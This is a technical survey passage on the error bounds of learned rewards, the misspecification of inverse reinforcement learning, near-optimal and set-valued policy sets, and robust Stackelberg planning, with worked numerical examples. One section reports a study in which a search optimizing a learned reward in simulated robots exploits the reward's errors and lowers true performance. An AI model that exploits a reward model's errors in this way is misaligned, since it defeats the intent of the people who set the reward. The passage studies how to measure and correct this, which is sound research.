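Here ‖r̂‖₂ measures the size of the learned reward, and K is the same coverage limit as in their average-error bound. If K = 3, γ = 0.95 and the root-mean-square reward is 0.5, a correlation of 0.98 corresponds to an EPIC distance of 0.1 and a tolerance of 48, which is larger than the maximum possible return of 20. Reducing the tolerance to 2 requires a correlation of about 0.99997.

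The STARC distances (for Standardised Reward Comparison) of Skalse and colleagues also ignore redistribution among next states, such as paying 10 for one of two equally likely states and −10 for the other instead of nothing for both. EPIC counts this as a difference. STARC then divides each reward by its remaining size and measures the distance d between the results. For any two policies that the second reward ranks in one order, the loss under the first reward from accepting that ranking is at most

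U · (best return − worst return) · d,

where U is a constant that does not depend on the two rewards. There is also a lower bound of the same form, so a small distance is both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss.

Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's bound on the loss is proportional to ‖r‖₂. Rewards like the 10 and −10 above can make ‖r‖₂ large even when the returns of the best and worst policies differ by only 0.01. A loss of 0.01 is then negligible relative to ‖r‖₂, although it is the largest loss possible in that environment. Skalse and colleagues instead measure loss relative to the range of returns, and prove that EPIC gives no upper bound on this relative loss. It gives no lower bound either, since two rewards that rank all policies identically can have a positive EPIC distance.

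This is less of a problem for choosing ε, because the tolerance is an absolute amount and EPIC's original inequality still holds. The set therefore still contains the true policy, though it may also contain every other policy. EPIC also has an advantage for planners because it does not depend on how actions lead to new states. STARC does, so a planner whose plans change those dynamics must recompute it for each plan.

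With r̂ as the first reward, STARC gives a tolerance ε equal to U times the distance d times the range of learned returns, which the planner can compute. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, scale the distance from 0 for rewards that rank all policies alike to 1 for rewards that rank them in opposite order. At a distance of 1, the agent's best policy is the worst one under r̂, so U must be at least 1 on this scale. A distance of 0.1 therefore can't justify a tolerance below 10 percent of the range.

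The harder problem is that d compares the learned reward with the true one, and Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely possible outside benchmarks. They suggest building one accurate but expensive stand-in for the true reward and measuring cheaper models against it. A model's distance from the true reward is then at most its distance from the stand-in plus the stand-in's error, which still needs a bound.

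Estimating the distance is also difficult in large environments. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with actual loss was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. In a simulated robot arm with continuous movement, they had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimate was 0.90 for two rewards that differed only by shaping, whose true distance is 0, and 1.71 for a reward and its negative. Such estimates can rank reward models, but they are too inaccurate to set ε.

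### Rewards inferred from behavior

Inferring a reward from an agent's behavior, known as *inverse reinforcement learning*, introduces another source of error. It requires a behavior model, such as quantal response, that describes how an agent with a given reward acts. If this model is slightly wrong, the inferred reward may be wrong even with unlimited data.

Skalse and Abate show that, for any behavior model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward, two rewards can rank all policies in nearly opposite order and still produce almost identical behavior. The simplest example is again a tiny multiple of a reward and the same multiple of its negative, since an agent with either one acts almost at random. As before, an absolute ε covers this case.

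Errors in the discount factor are harder to tolerate. In an example adapted from Skalse and Abate, an agent can go straight to its destination for a reward of 0, or take a detour in two steps. The detour pays −0.5 and then 0 under reward A, and −95.5 and then 100 under reward B. If the agent discounts at 0.95, the detour is worth −0.5 under both, so observing the agent cannot distinguish them. If the agent actually discounts at 0.96, it still avoids the detour under A but prefers it under B, where it is worth 0.5. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, allows this kind of confusion between some rewards with a STARC distance of at least 0.5, the value for unrelated rewards.

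The same holds for errors about the dynamics. On a slippery floor, a robot that steers right moves straight right or along either diagonal, each with probability one third. A reward of 1 for all three moves has the same expected value as a reward of −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. On a dry floor, where the robot always moves straight, steering right yields 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

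A wrong value for λ in quantal response does no such harm, because it only rescales the inferred reward. For example, an analyst who assumes twice the agent's actual precision infers a reward half as large. But this rescaling also changes the units of ε.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach both a pessimistic and an optimistic result. They describe the reward by parameters θ, which they fit by maximum likelihood. When actions are continuous, they prove that for any data set and any assumed human model, the true human model can be arbitrarily close to the assumed one and the squared error in θ can still exceed half its largest possible value. This holds even if every recorded action is the one the person was most likely to take.

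In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether high or low numbers give more reward. The person follows quantal response, except that when θ is almost 0, so that low numbers are better, the person greatly overrates a tiny interval around 1. The analyst sees one choice, the number 1, and infers a θ near 1. Shrinking the interval brings the assumed and true models arbitrarily close together without improving the inference. Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial and consider it unlikely in practice, because it places the bias exactly on the recorded actions.

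Their optimistic theorem assumes that a single θ fits the data best and that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in θ, with curvature at least c. Roughly, once an action becomes less likely as a parameter rises, it cannot become more likely again. Under these assumptions, the expected squared error in θ is at most 2/c times the KL divergence between the true and assumed policies, averaged over the states that the person visits. Sensible behavior can violate the concavity assumption. For example, they describe a small grid in which moving up is the best choice when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

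They tested the theorem in three small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The simulated people underestimated how often moves have unintended results, discounted the future too heavily, misjudged the craft's thrust or were still learning to play. In every case, the reward error rose gradually with the divergence between the models. To test real behavior, they trained a policy to imitate ten people, who tended to crash before moving far enough sideways. As the assumed model moved from near-optimal play toward this imitation, the error in the inferred pad location fell steadily.

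These findings do not contradict Skalse and Abate, because the possible rewards differ between the two papers. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, only one number was unknown, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad, so a pair like A and B above could not arise. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid their negative results, provided that the true reward is among those that remain. A planner who uses a simple parametric reward therefore relies on that assumption as well as on the data. Even then, the guaranteed bound is large. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.96, Hong and colleagues' formula bounds the divergence by 40, before applying the factor 2/c and converting an error in θ into an error in the reward.

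### A robot that searches against its reward model

Real reward models might still avoid the worst cases. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) examines this in simulated robotics. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once someone optimizes it. At every step, a search algorithm takes the plan of a cloned policy, which imitates recorded behavior, and creates 256 random variations of it, each 20 actions long. It scores each variation with the learned reward and averages them with weights proportional to exp(score/λ). The robot carries out the first action of the average, and the search starts again. A lower λ puts more weight on the top-scoring variations, so the search optimizes the learned reward more strongly. The search uses the true physics simulator, so errors in predicting motion play no part.

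In two of the tasks, a two-legged robot ran (HalfCheetah) and a one-legged robot hopped (Hopper). The reward model for each of these was trained on 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons. In the other tasks, a robot arm opened a drawer, slid a plate or opened a window. For the arm, Bakshi and Bose generated comparisons with a noisy simulated judge, and also compared pairs of clips themselves without seeing the true returns. Held-out accuracy, the share of new comparisons that the reward model predicts correctly, ranged from 0.75 to 0.97. The table gives the average true return.

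| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no search | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Hard search, true reward | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
| Gentle search, learned reward | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Hard search, learned reward | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Calibrated search, learned reward | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

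Hard search on the learned reward did worse than the cloned policy in all five settings. With the human labels, it cut the true return by 76 percent, from 898 to 216, and the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. With the true reward, the same search improved on the cloned policy everywhere except on Hopper, where the robot often fell over after the 20 steps that the search looks ahead. Raising the number of synthetic labels to 2,000 made hard search safe on the drawer but did not help on the plate, where it still scored only 319. The exception was opening the window, where search helped with every number of labels.

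The reward model with the worst result also had the best held-out accuracy, 0.97. The human labels matched the true ranking on 97.6 percent of the pairs the labeler could decide, but 55 of the 300 pairs were too close to decide. Hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when Bakshi and Bose put every pair in its true order, but in none with only the decided pairs in true order. The search has to choose among near-identical plans, so it depends on the close comparisons that accuracy on decided pairs leaves out.

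A learned reward's accuracy on other data does not bound its error on the plans that the search considers. The drawer model with 500 synthetic labels had a held-out accuracy of 0.88, but its scores for the variations that the search considered correlated at only 0.07 with their true returns. The Hopper model's correlation with the true reward was 0.08 on single steps of its training data but 0.66 on the variations.

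The proposed correction starts from a lower bound on the true gain, which is the predicted gain minus σs. Here σ is the standard deviation of the reward model's error across the variations, and s measures how far the search shifts weight away from an equal average. If the search weights the best k of N variations equally and ignores the rest, s is √(N/k − 1), or about 16 for the single best of 256. Bakshi and Bose derive the weights that maximize this lower bound. These weights are zero below a cutoff score and rise linearly above it. If σ is as large as the spread of the scores, no search can guarantee a gain, and the best choice is an equal average.

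The estimate of σ comes from 100 pairs of the search's own variations. Each pair is ranked by true return, and c is the share of pairs that the reward model puts in the same order. The formula sin(π(c − ½)) converts c into a correlation. If the model orders 75 percent of the pairs correctly, the correlation is 0.71 and σ is 0.71 times the spread of the scores. At 50 percent, the correlation is zero and the robot doesn't search.

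The calibrated search kept 94 percent of the cloned policy's return on the drawer and 86 percent on the plate with synthetic labels, and succeeded in every run. With human labels the method never searched, which lost some return on the window task. A real robot also has no access to true returns, so a person would have to rank the 100 pairs. When the author who had labeled the training data ranked them, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs, because the rankings and the reward model shared the same mistakes. With the other author's rankings it opened in all 10. Disagreement among several trained reward models understated the error by a factor of up to 2.8, for a similar reason. Using half of 500 labels on the search's own trajectories raised hard search's return on the drawer from 504 to 834.

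The evidence comes from simulated tasks and small networks, with human labels from two people and 10 runs in most settings. It also concerns an agent that optimizes the learned reward, whereas a planner uses the learned reward to predict an agent that optimizes something else. But the inequality applies to both. Let σ now be the spread of the reward error per step over the data, and let s(π) measure how far the states and actions that π visits depart from the data. Combined with the occupancy bound, the inequality limits the shortfall of the agent's true policy π\* to

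σ · [s(π̂) + s(π\*)] / (1−γ).

With σ = 0.05, γ = 0.95 and two policies that each keep to half of the data, both values of s are 1 and the limit is 2. If π\* keeps to only 1 percent of the data, its s is about 10 and the limit rises to about 11, although the held-out error is unchanged. A small held-out error therefore does not justify a small ε, because a held-out test estimates σ but not s(π\*). The planner also needs evidence about the behavior its plans would cause, such as comparisons between replies to a proposed tax schedule, or records of how far people's past choices fell short of optimal under r̂.

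## Does the set include behavior that no small reward error would produce?

A planner with a valid bound on the reward error can be sure that the near-optimal set contains the agent's true policy. But the set may also contain policies that only a much larger error could explain, in which case the planner is preparing for agents that its bound rules out.

### Definite choices and random ones

When an agent makes one definite choice among fixed options, a reward error of no more than ε/2 could produce any choice whose learned payoff is within ε of the best. Adding ε/2 to that option's payoff and subtracting ε/2 from all the others makes it at least as good as any of them. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, prove the same for games in which every player picks a definite action.

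Zhao and colleagues go further and assert, in the proof of their Proposition 1, that the approximate equilibria with tolerance ε are exactly the equilibria under rewards changed by up to ε/2, including those in which agents randomize. This is false even for a single agent with two options.

Suppose an agent chooses between options worth 0 and −1 and picks the worse one 1 percent of the time. Its shortfall is 0.01, so the policy belongs to the set at ε = 0.01. But the value of a random choice is a weighted average of its options' values, so this policy is optimal only if the options tie. Making them tie takes an error of 0.5 on each payoff, in opposite directions. If the supposed equivalence held, an error of 0.005 would be enough.

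If the bad option reduces the planner's value by 50, a 1 percent chance of it reduces the worst-case value by 0.5. A planner who chose ε = 0.01 because the reward error is at most 0.005 would accept that reduction to guard against an agent that the planner's own assumptions rule out. Mailath and colleagues had already published a counterexample of this kind, a two-by-two game in which one player puts probability ε on an action that is a full unit worse. They attribute the problem to strategies that put a small probability on an action far from optimal.

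Balcan and Braverman (2010), in *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games*, give the condition that does work. They call an approximate equilibrium *well-supported* if every action a player uses with positive probability is within the tolerance of that player's best reply. For two-player games, they show that the well-supported equilibria with tolerance 2δ are precisely the exact equilibria of games whose payoffs differ by at most δ. Their construction shifts the payoff of every action in use to δ below the best payoff, which never requires a change of more than δ, and lowers the payoff of any unused action that still exceeds this level.

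In Samuelson's game, if the set includes randomized replies, the planner abandons row T once ε exceeds 0.02, which corresponds to a reward error of 0.01. But R is one unit worse for the column player, who would not play it unless the reward error reached 0.5, which corresponds to ε = 1. The threshold that Zhao and colleagues give is therefore correct for reward error, but not for the set they define.

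In a one-shot decision, a planner can therefore fix the set easily by keeping only the options that are each within 2δ of the best and checking them one at a time. It does not need to check mixtures of those options, because no mixture is worse for the planner than the worst option in it.

### Mistakes in rare states

The repair fails when decisions follow one another, for a reason that Mailath and colleagues credit to a referee. Suppose the agent sees a random number between 0 and 1 before it acts, and takes the bad option only when the number is below 0.01. An outsider sees the same behavior as before, but the agent now makes a definite choice in every situation, and in one situation out of a hundred it gives up a full unit.

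Real environments include many such draws, including illnesses, audits and equipment failures. If an agent reaches a state with probability p, a loss of c in that state lowers the return from the start by pc. The near-optimal set therefore allows a loss of up to ε/p there. With ε = 0.1 and p = 0.001, the allowed loss is 100. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is also 100, so the set does not restrict what the agent does in that state.

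Delay has the same effect as rarity. At γ = 0.95, a loss 100 steps from now is discounted to 0.6 percent of its size, so with a tolerance of 0.1 the agent can give up about 17 units of reward at that step.

Mailath and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, modelled on Radner's 1980 work on collusion among a few firms. In each round, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Suppose there are 46 rounds, γ is 0.95, and both players cooperate until somebody defects. The only profitable deviation is to defect in the last round. This gains 1, which is worth 0.099 when discounted to the first round, so cooperation throughout is an approximate equilibrium at ε = 0.1. A competition authority that used this set would have to plan for 46 rounds of collusion. But in the last round,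 each player gives up 1 by cooperating, and only a reward error of at least 0.5 could make that optimal. If the players must be within ε of their best reply at every point of the game, and ε is below 1, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round.

### Three sets, one inside another

These examples suggest three sets. The *small set* contains the policies that are exactly optimal, from every state, for some reward within δ of the learned one. The *middle set* contains the policies whose shortfall under the learned reward is at most ε from every state. The *large set*, which is the near-optimal set as defined so far, requires a shortfall of at most ε only from the start.

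When ε = 2δ/(1−γ), the small set is inside the middle one because the bound linking reward error to shortfall holds from every state. The middle set is inside the large one because the starting state is one of those states.

Using the earlier numbers (rewards between 0 and 1, δ = 0.05, γ = 0.95 and ε = 2), we can compare three households. The first takes a job worth 0.05 less to it each year than the best one. The second behaves optimally except that it once throws away a tax refund worth 1. The third could earn a reward of 1 every year, but with probability 0.1 it suffers a setback at the outset and earns nothing from then on, even though it still could.

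| Household | Shortfall from the start | Largest shortfall from any state | Reward error needed to explain it | Smallest set that contains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly worse job | 1 | 1 | 0.025 | Small |
| Discarded refund | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Middle |
| Gives up after a setback | 2 | 20 | 0.5 | Large |

The first two households have the same shortfall, but it would take very different reward errors to explain each one. The job's disadvantage is spread over an effective horizon of 20 years, so a small error repeated each year accounts for all of it. The refund is lost in a single step and the future is the same either way, so the error in that step must cover the whole loss. No randomness is involved. The tolerance of 2 had to be large enough to cover errors that build up over the whole horizon, so it also allows a policy to lose the full 2 in a single step.

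Mailath and colleagues' theorem for games over time has the same gap. In one direction, it gives the familiar tolerance of 2δ/(1−γ), which holds after every history. In the other direction, they show that a deterministic equilibrium within ε of optimal after every history is exactly optimal in some game whose rewards differ by less than ε/2. Their proof adds a bonus to each player's reward for taking the prescribed action, just large enough to offset the loss from taking it, and then lowers all rewards by ε/2. With ε = 2, the theorem allows rewards that only run from 0 to 1 to change by up to 1, whereas the planner started from an error of 0.05.

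The bonus argument also yields a test. A planner can compute how much each action loses if the agent takes it now and behaves optimally afterward. If a policy, random or not, uses only actions that lose at most 2δ, then bonuses can make all those actions tie, and the policy is exactly optimal for some reward within δ. The test is sufficient but not necessary. For example, the slightly worse job fails the test if the household commits to it for good, because that one decision loses 1, which is more than 0.1. If the household could change jobs every year, each year's choice would lose only 0.05 and the policy would pass.

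### Menus of near-optimal actions

*Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (Milani Fard and Pineau, 2014) proposes something close to the middle set for a different purpose, helping doctors choose treatments. A program that recommends a single treatment leaves a doctor no room to consider side effects or a patient's wishes, so the paper proposes a menu of actions in each state, which later authors call a *set-valued policy*. Whatever the doctor picks from the menus, now and at every later visit, the result must stay close to optimal from every state. To find the worst result the menus allow, Milani Fard and Pineau reverse the sign of all rewards and compute the best policy that keeps to the menus.

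A small example shows why menus are harder to build than they look. A patient needs two treatments, one at each of two visits. The best option at each visit is worth 1. The alternative is worth 0.88 at the first visit and 0.91 at the second. Future value is not discounted, and the doctor may lose at most 10 percent of the best remaining value.

The obvious rule, which admits every action that would be good enough if all later choices were optimal, can admit combinations of actions that fall below the limit. The first alternative qualifies because 0.88 + 1 = 1.88 exceeds the required 1.80, and the second also qualifies, but a doctor who picks both ends up with only 1.79.

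Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, correct this with what they call a near-greedy rule. Write ζ for the fraction of value that may be lost and V\*(s) for the best achievable return from state s. The menu at s is

Π(s) = { a : Q^Π(s, a) ≥ (1−ζ) · V\*(s) }

where Q^Π(s, a) is the return from taking action a now and then the worst permitted action at every later step. In the example, the second menu offers both treatments. The first alternative is then worth only 0.88 + 0.91 = 1.79 in the worst case, so the first menu offers just the best treatment.

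Tang and colleagues prove that these menus exist and are unique if rewards are never negative and the process never returns to a state. One can then build the menus backwards from the end, and they always include the best action. If the process can return to a state, no menu may satisfy the rule. In their example, γ is 0.9, ζ is 0.2, and an agent can either collect 1 and finish or take a detour that leads back to the same choice. If the menu leaves out the detour, the detour is worth 0.81, which is above the limit of 0.80, so it should be included. But once it is included, the agent could repeat it forever and collect nothing, so its worst-case value falls to 0 and it should be left out.

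The researchers tried the method on hospital records of 20,940 patients with sepsis, a severe infection that damages organs. Every four hours, the program chose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), with a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death. At ζ = 0.05, half of the 750 patient states had more than one acceptable treatment. The researchers could not try these menus of acceptable treatments on patients, so they used the records to estimate how a policy that nearly always chose from them would have performed. The estimates from two methods were 8 percent and 3 percent below the best single policy. Both estimates are for a mixture of menu choices, not the worst sequence of them. The theorem gives no guarantee here because the process has loops.

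For some patients, the highest doses of both treatments counted as nearly equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that their outcomes were similar either way. Although the two policies have almost the same return, they would look very different to someone planning the hospital's drug supply, and a tolerance can hide that difference.

For a planner, menus improve on the middle set by including an action only if the agent may take it every time. This excludes the policy that picks a terrible option 1 percent of the time, which the middle set admits. Menus also have a serious drawback, because they leave out some good behavior. Taking the alternative at the first visit and the best treatment at the second gives 1.88 and stays within the limit, but the near-greedy menus exclude it. Other menus could allow it only by removing the choice at the second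 visit. Milani Fard and Pineau give a similar example of two acceptable sets of menus whose union is not acceptable. There may be no single set of menus that covers the middle set, so a worst case computed over menus may miss what the agent does.

Prediction and recommendation also require opposite responses to uncertainty about the reward. A planner predicting an agent has to include every policy that is optimal for at least one plausible reward, while a doctor needs treatments that are good under all of them. Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, build menus of the second kind. They limit the loss in every state under every plausible combination of rewards and transition probabilities, measured against the optimum for that combination. In a study of blood pressure treatment, they modelled about 32 million adults for whom more than one treatment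 was admissible. For 93.6 percent of them, they could guarantee a choice of treatments that loses at most 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, or about 11 days in full health. When they built the menus from a single forecast of each patient's blood pressure and cholesterol, only 0.2 percent met the same limit.

Song and Marrero, like the earlier authors, judge a menu by the worst sequence of choices from it. Chambaz and Shalit (2026), in *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, instead judge it with a model of how clinicians choose among the options, and apply this method to trauma care and in-vitro fertilization. A planner that knew enough about the agent's habits could also model how the agent chooses from the near-optimal set, but the set is meant for planners without that knowledge.

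### Mistakes that reward error does not explain

The case against the large set assumes that only the learned reward can be wrong, but agents also make mistakes. A careless agent might ordinarily pick the −1 option 1 percent of the time. Quantal response predicts that behavior at a precision of λ = 4.6, with no error in the reward. The two models differ when mistakes lose more reward. If the bad option's reward is −100 instead of −1, quantal response at the same precision gives it a probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁰, while the near-optimal set with ε = 0.01 still allows the agent to choose it up to one time in 10,000. Which model is more accurate depends on whether agents become more careful as the potential loss grows.

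Trained systems may not act near-optimally in every state. Training by trial and error usually aims to maximize the return from the start. A state that turns up once in a thousand runs contributes a thousandth of its loss to that return, and the system gets little practice in it. If training stops ε short of the optimum, we know only that the policy belongs to the larger set, where return from the start is within ε of optimal, and the entire shortfall could come from one rare disaster.

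Game theorists often discard an equilibrium because it disappears when the payoffs change slightly. Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan (2012) prove in *Epsilon-equilibria of perturbed games* that for any equilibrium and any sequence of ever smaller changes to the game, the changed games have approximate equilibria that converge to the original equilibrium. Arguments that rule out behavior by perturbing the payoffs therefore depend on the assumption that agents reply without even slight errors. A planner who shrinks the large set to the small one relies on the same assumption.

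The tolerance for an agent that stops κ short of its own optimum is 2δ/(1−γ) + κ, which lets the agent use the allowance for reward error on careless mistakes. The planner can keep the two allowances separate by considering every policy within κ of optimal for some reward within δ. In the example with payoffs of 0 and −1, let δ be 0.005 and κ be 0.001. The combined tolerance is 0.011, so the agent may take the bad option up to 1.1 percent of the time, and the planner's expected loss is as high as 0.55. With separate allowances, the agent's true reward favors the good option by at least 0.99, so an agent loss of at most 0.001 permits the bad option only about 0.1 percent of the time, and the planner's expected loss falls to 0.05. The planner then needs a separate estimate of κ, which takes evidence of how often such agents act against known preferences.

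## How much does the planner give up by guarding against the whole set?

A larger tolerance protects the planner against more kinds of behavior but lowers its guaranteed payoff. Gan and colleagues measure the loss against the *ordinary optimum*, the planner's best payoff when the agent replies optimally and breaks ties in the planner's favor. They scale all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and assume the agent doesn't randomize. Their set includes only replies that fall short of the agent's best payoff by strictly less than the tolerance ε (δ in their notation). The plan with the best worst-case value, together with the reply in the set that is worst for the planner, forms a *robust Stackelberg equilibrium*.

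### A matching game

Suppose the planner and the agent each have two options. The agent earns 1 for matching the planner's action and 0 otherwise. The planner earns something only if the agent gives response 1. Each cell lists the planner's payoff first.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **First action** | 0.4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Second action** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The planner would like to play its second action while the agent gives response 1, but the agent gives response 1 only if the first action is likely enough. If the planner plays the second action with probability x, the agent expects 1 − x from response 1 and x from response 2. While the agent gives response 1, the planner earns 0.4 + 0.6x. The ordinary optimum is x = 0.5, where the agent is indifferent and the planner earns 0.7.

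Any positive tolerance admits response 2 at that plan, and the worst-case value drops to 0. To rule out response 2, the planner must make it fall short by at least ε, so 1 − 2x ≥ ε. The best such plan is x = (1 − ε)/2, which guarantees 0.7 − 0.3ε. With ε = 0.2, the planner plays its second action 40 percent of the time and secures 0.64, giving up 0.06 to avoid a worst case of 0.

Under the robust plan, response 2 falls short by exactly ε, so the plan works only because the set excludes responses on its boundary. If the set included them, this game would have no best plan. Gan and colleagues construct a game with the same problem to justify the strict inequality that excludes the boundary, and they prove that a best plan always exists under that inequality. They also point out an inconsistency in the earlier formulation by Pita and colleagues, in which the agent effectively breaks ties against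 the leader inside the set but in the leader's favor on its boundary.

### The inducibility gap

The price of robustness depends on how strongly the planner can make the agent prefer a given reply. For each reply, take the plan that gives it the largest lead over the agent's next-best reply. The *inducibility gap* Δ is the smallest of these leads. With v(x, j) for the agent's payoff from reply j under plan x,

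Δ = min over j of { max over x of [ v(x, j) − max over j′ ≠ j of v(x, j′) ] }.

In the matching game Δ is 1, because either action, played for certain, gives the matching response a lead of 1. (Gan and colleagues also print a formula with the outer minimum and maximum in the opposite order. That version can never be positive, since at most one reply can lead under any single plan.)

Their main bound says that for ε below Δ, the best worst-case value is at least

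(1 − ε/Δ) · U\*,

where U\* is the ordinary optimum. The proof constructs a plan that achieves this. Let x\* be the ordinary plan and j\* the reply it relies on, and let y be a plan under which j\* leads by at least Δ. The planner follows x\* with probability 1 − ε/Δ and y with probability ε/Δ. Under x\*, the reply j\* is at least as good for the agent as any other. The agent's expected payoff is linear in the plan, so under the mixture j\* leads by at least

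(1 − ε/Δ) · 0 + (ε/Δ) · Δ = ε.

Every other reply now falls short of j\* by at least ε, so j\* is the only reply in the set. The planner earns U\* when it follows x\* and at least 0 when it follows y, which gives the bound.

In the matching game with ε = 0.2, the bound is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, below the 0.64 that the planner can guarantee. The bound is lower because the proof allows for y giving the planner a payoff of 0. Here y is the first action, which gives a payoff of 0.4. The loss from mixing is ε/Δ times the difference between U\* and that payoff, or 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

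By a similar mixture argument, if the tolerance rises from ε to ε′, both below Δ, the planner keeps at least a fraction (Δ − ε′)/(Δ − ε) of its guaranteed value. With Δ = 1, it loses at most an eighth of that value when the tolerance goes from 0.2 to 0.3. The guaranteed value is therefore continuous below Δ, and if Δ is positive, it approaches the ordinary optimum as ε shrinks to zero. A planner that slightly misjudges ε loses little unless ε is close to Δ.

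Above Δ, the value can drop suddenly as ε grows. In the matching game it is 0.4 at ε = 1, but any larger tolerance admits response 2 under every plan, and the guarantee falls to 0. Gan and colleagues give an example with several drops. The planner's favorite outcome is worth 1 to it, but the agent's lead for the required reply is at most some small amount, say 0.05. The next outcomes are worth 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, with leads of up to 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, and the last is worth 0.2, with a lead of up to 1. The guarantee drops each time ε passes one of these leads, so a planner who can't tell whether ε is 0.04 or 0.06 doesn't know whether it can secure 1 or only 0.8.

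### Where the bound applies

The mixing argument works only if the planner can randomize without showing the agent the result. Police can do this with patrols, but a tax authority has to publish its schedule, so households respond to the schedule that was drawn rather than to the mixture.

The bound also weakens when the agent makes a sequence of decisions, because each complete policy then counts as a separate reply. In the running example, the largest possible return is 20 and ε is 2. If two policies differ only in a state that the agent reaches with probability 0.001, their returns are within 0.02 of each other under every plan. Neither can lead by more than that, so Δ is at most 0.02 and the theorem guarantees nothing. The planner can avoid this by grouping policies that are nearly equivalent for its own payoff. The mixing proof still works if y gives the intended policy a large lead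 over everything outside its group. The guarantee then falls further by at most the largest difference in the planner's payoff within the group.

Gan and colleagues argue that a positive Δ is a mild assumption for the ordinary optimum, since a planner can delete replies that are never optimal. With a positive tolerance, the planner can't always delete them, because a reply that is never optimal may still be near-optimal, as R is in Samuelson's game.

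The agent must also care only about its expected payoff. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, studies players who dislike uncertain results. In one example, the leader can earn 0.5 only if the follower randomizes evenly, which the follower is willing to do under exactly one of the leader's plans. Under every other plan, the follower chooses a single action with certainty and the leader gets 0.25, so the leader cannot induce even randomization by changing its plan slightly.

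### When robustness is free and when it is expensive

If the ordinary plan gives the intended reply a lead, the planner loses nothing until ε exceeds that lead. In another of Gan and colleagues' games, the lead is 0.2, so the guarantee stays at its maximum of 1 up to ε = 0.2, then falls linearly to 0 at ε = 1.

Whether such a lead exists depends largely on whether the ordinary plan is randomized. Bulinski and colleagues' result on ties implies that the sudden loss at x = 0.5 in the matching game is typical of randomized optima. They add that if the follower's payoffs are random as well as the leader's, then with probability one an optimal plan without randomization has a single best reply, and therefore a lead. They also show that a bad reply at a randomized optimum seldom does only a tiny amount of harm. If the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly from −W to W, then for large W the probability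 that the optimum is randomized and the bad reply lowers the leader's payoff by at most g is at most a constant times g/W. The constant depends only on how many actions the players have.

A planner might hope to avoid the robust calculation by using the ordinary plan or the maximin plan. Gan and colleagues rule this out with a game in which both do badly:

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
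| **Ordinary plan** | 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| **Robust plan** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| **Maximin plan** | 0.25, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.5 |

For any positive ε up to 0.5, the robust plan guarantees 0.5, while the ordinary and maximin plans guarantee 0.25. The ordinary plan relies on the agent choosing reply 1 over reply 2, though both give the agent the same payoff. The maximin plan protects against reply 3, although under the robust plan that reply would lower the agent's payoff by 0.5. Replies 1 and 2 tie under every plan, so Δ is 0 and even the smallest positive tolerance reduces the planner's value from 1 to 0.5.

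The robust plan does not always reduce the set to a single reply. In a game constructed by Gan and colleagues, setting Δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.2 gives the planner an ordinary optimum of 0.5, but another reply that is equally good for the agent would lower the planner's payoff to 0.4. Excluding that reply would require a change of plan that lowers the payoff to 0.3, so the planner does better to accept the risk.

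### Randomized replies cost more

The near-optimal set as first defined also contains randomized policies, which make robustness much more expensive. Return to the matching game and let m = 1 − 2x be the lead of response 1. The agent can now give response 2 with probability up to ε/m, since that lowers its expected payoff by ε. The planner's worst-case value is

(0.7 − 0.3m) · (1 − ε/m).

A larger lead m lowers the first factor but raises the second, because it leaves the agent less room to deviate. When ε is at most 3/7, the best lead is m = √(7ε/3), which guarantees the planner (√0.7 − √(0.3ε))². For larger tolerances up to 1, the planner always plays its first action and guarantees itself 0.4(1 − ε).

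| Tolerance ε | Guarantee against single replies | Guarantee against randomized replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.697 | 0.611 |
| 0.05 | 0.685 | 0.510 |
| 0.2 | 0.640 | 0.350 |
| 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0 |

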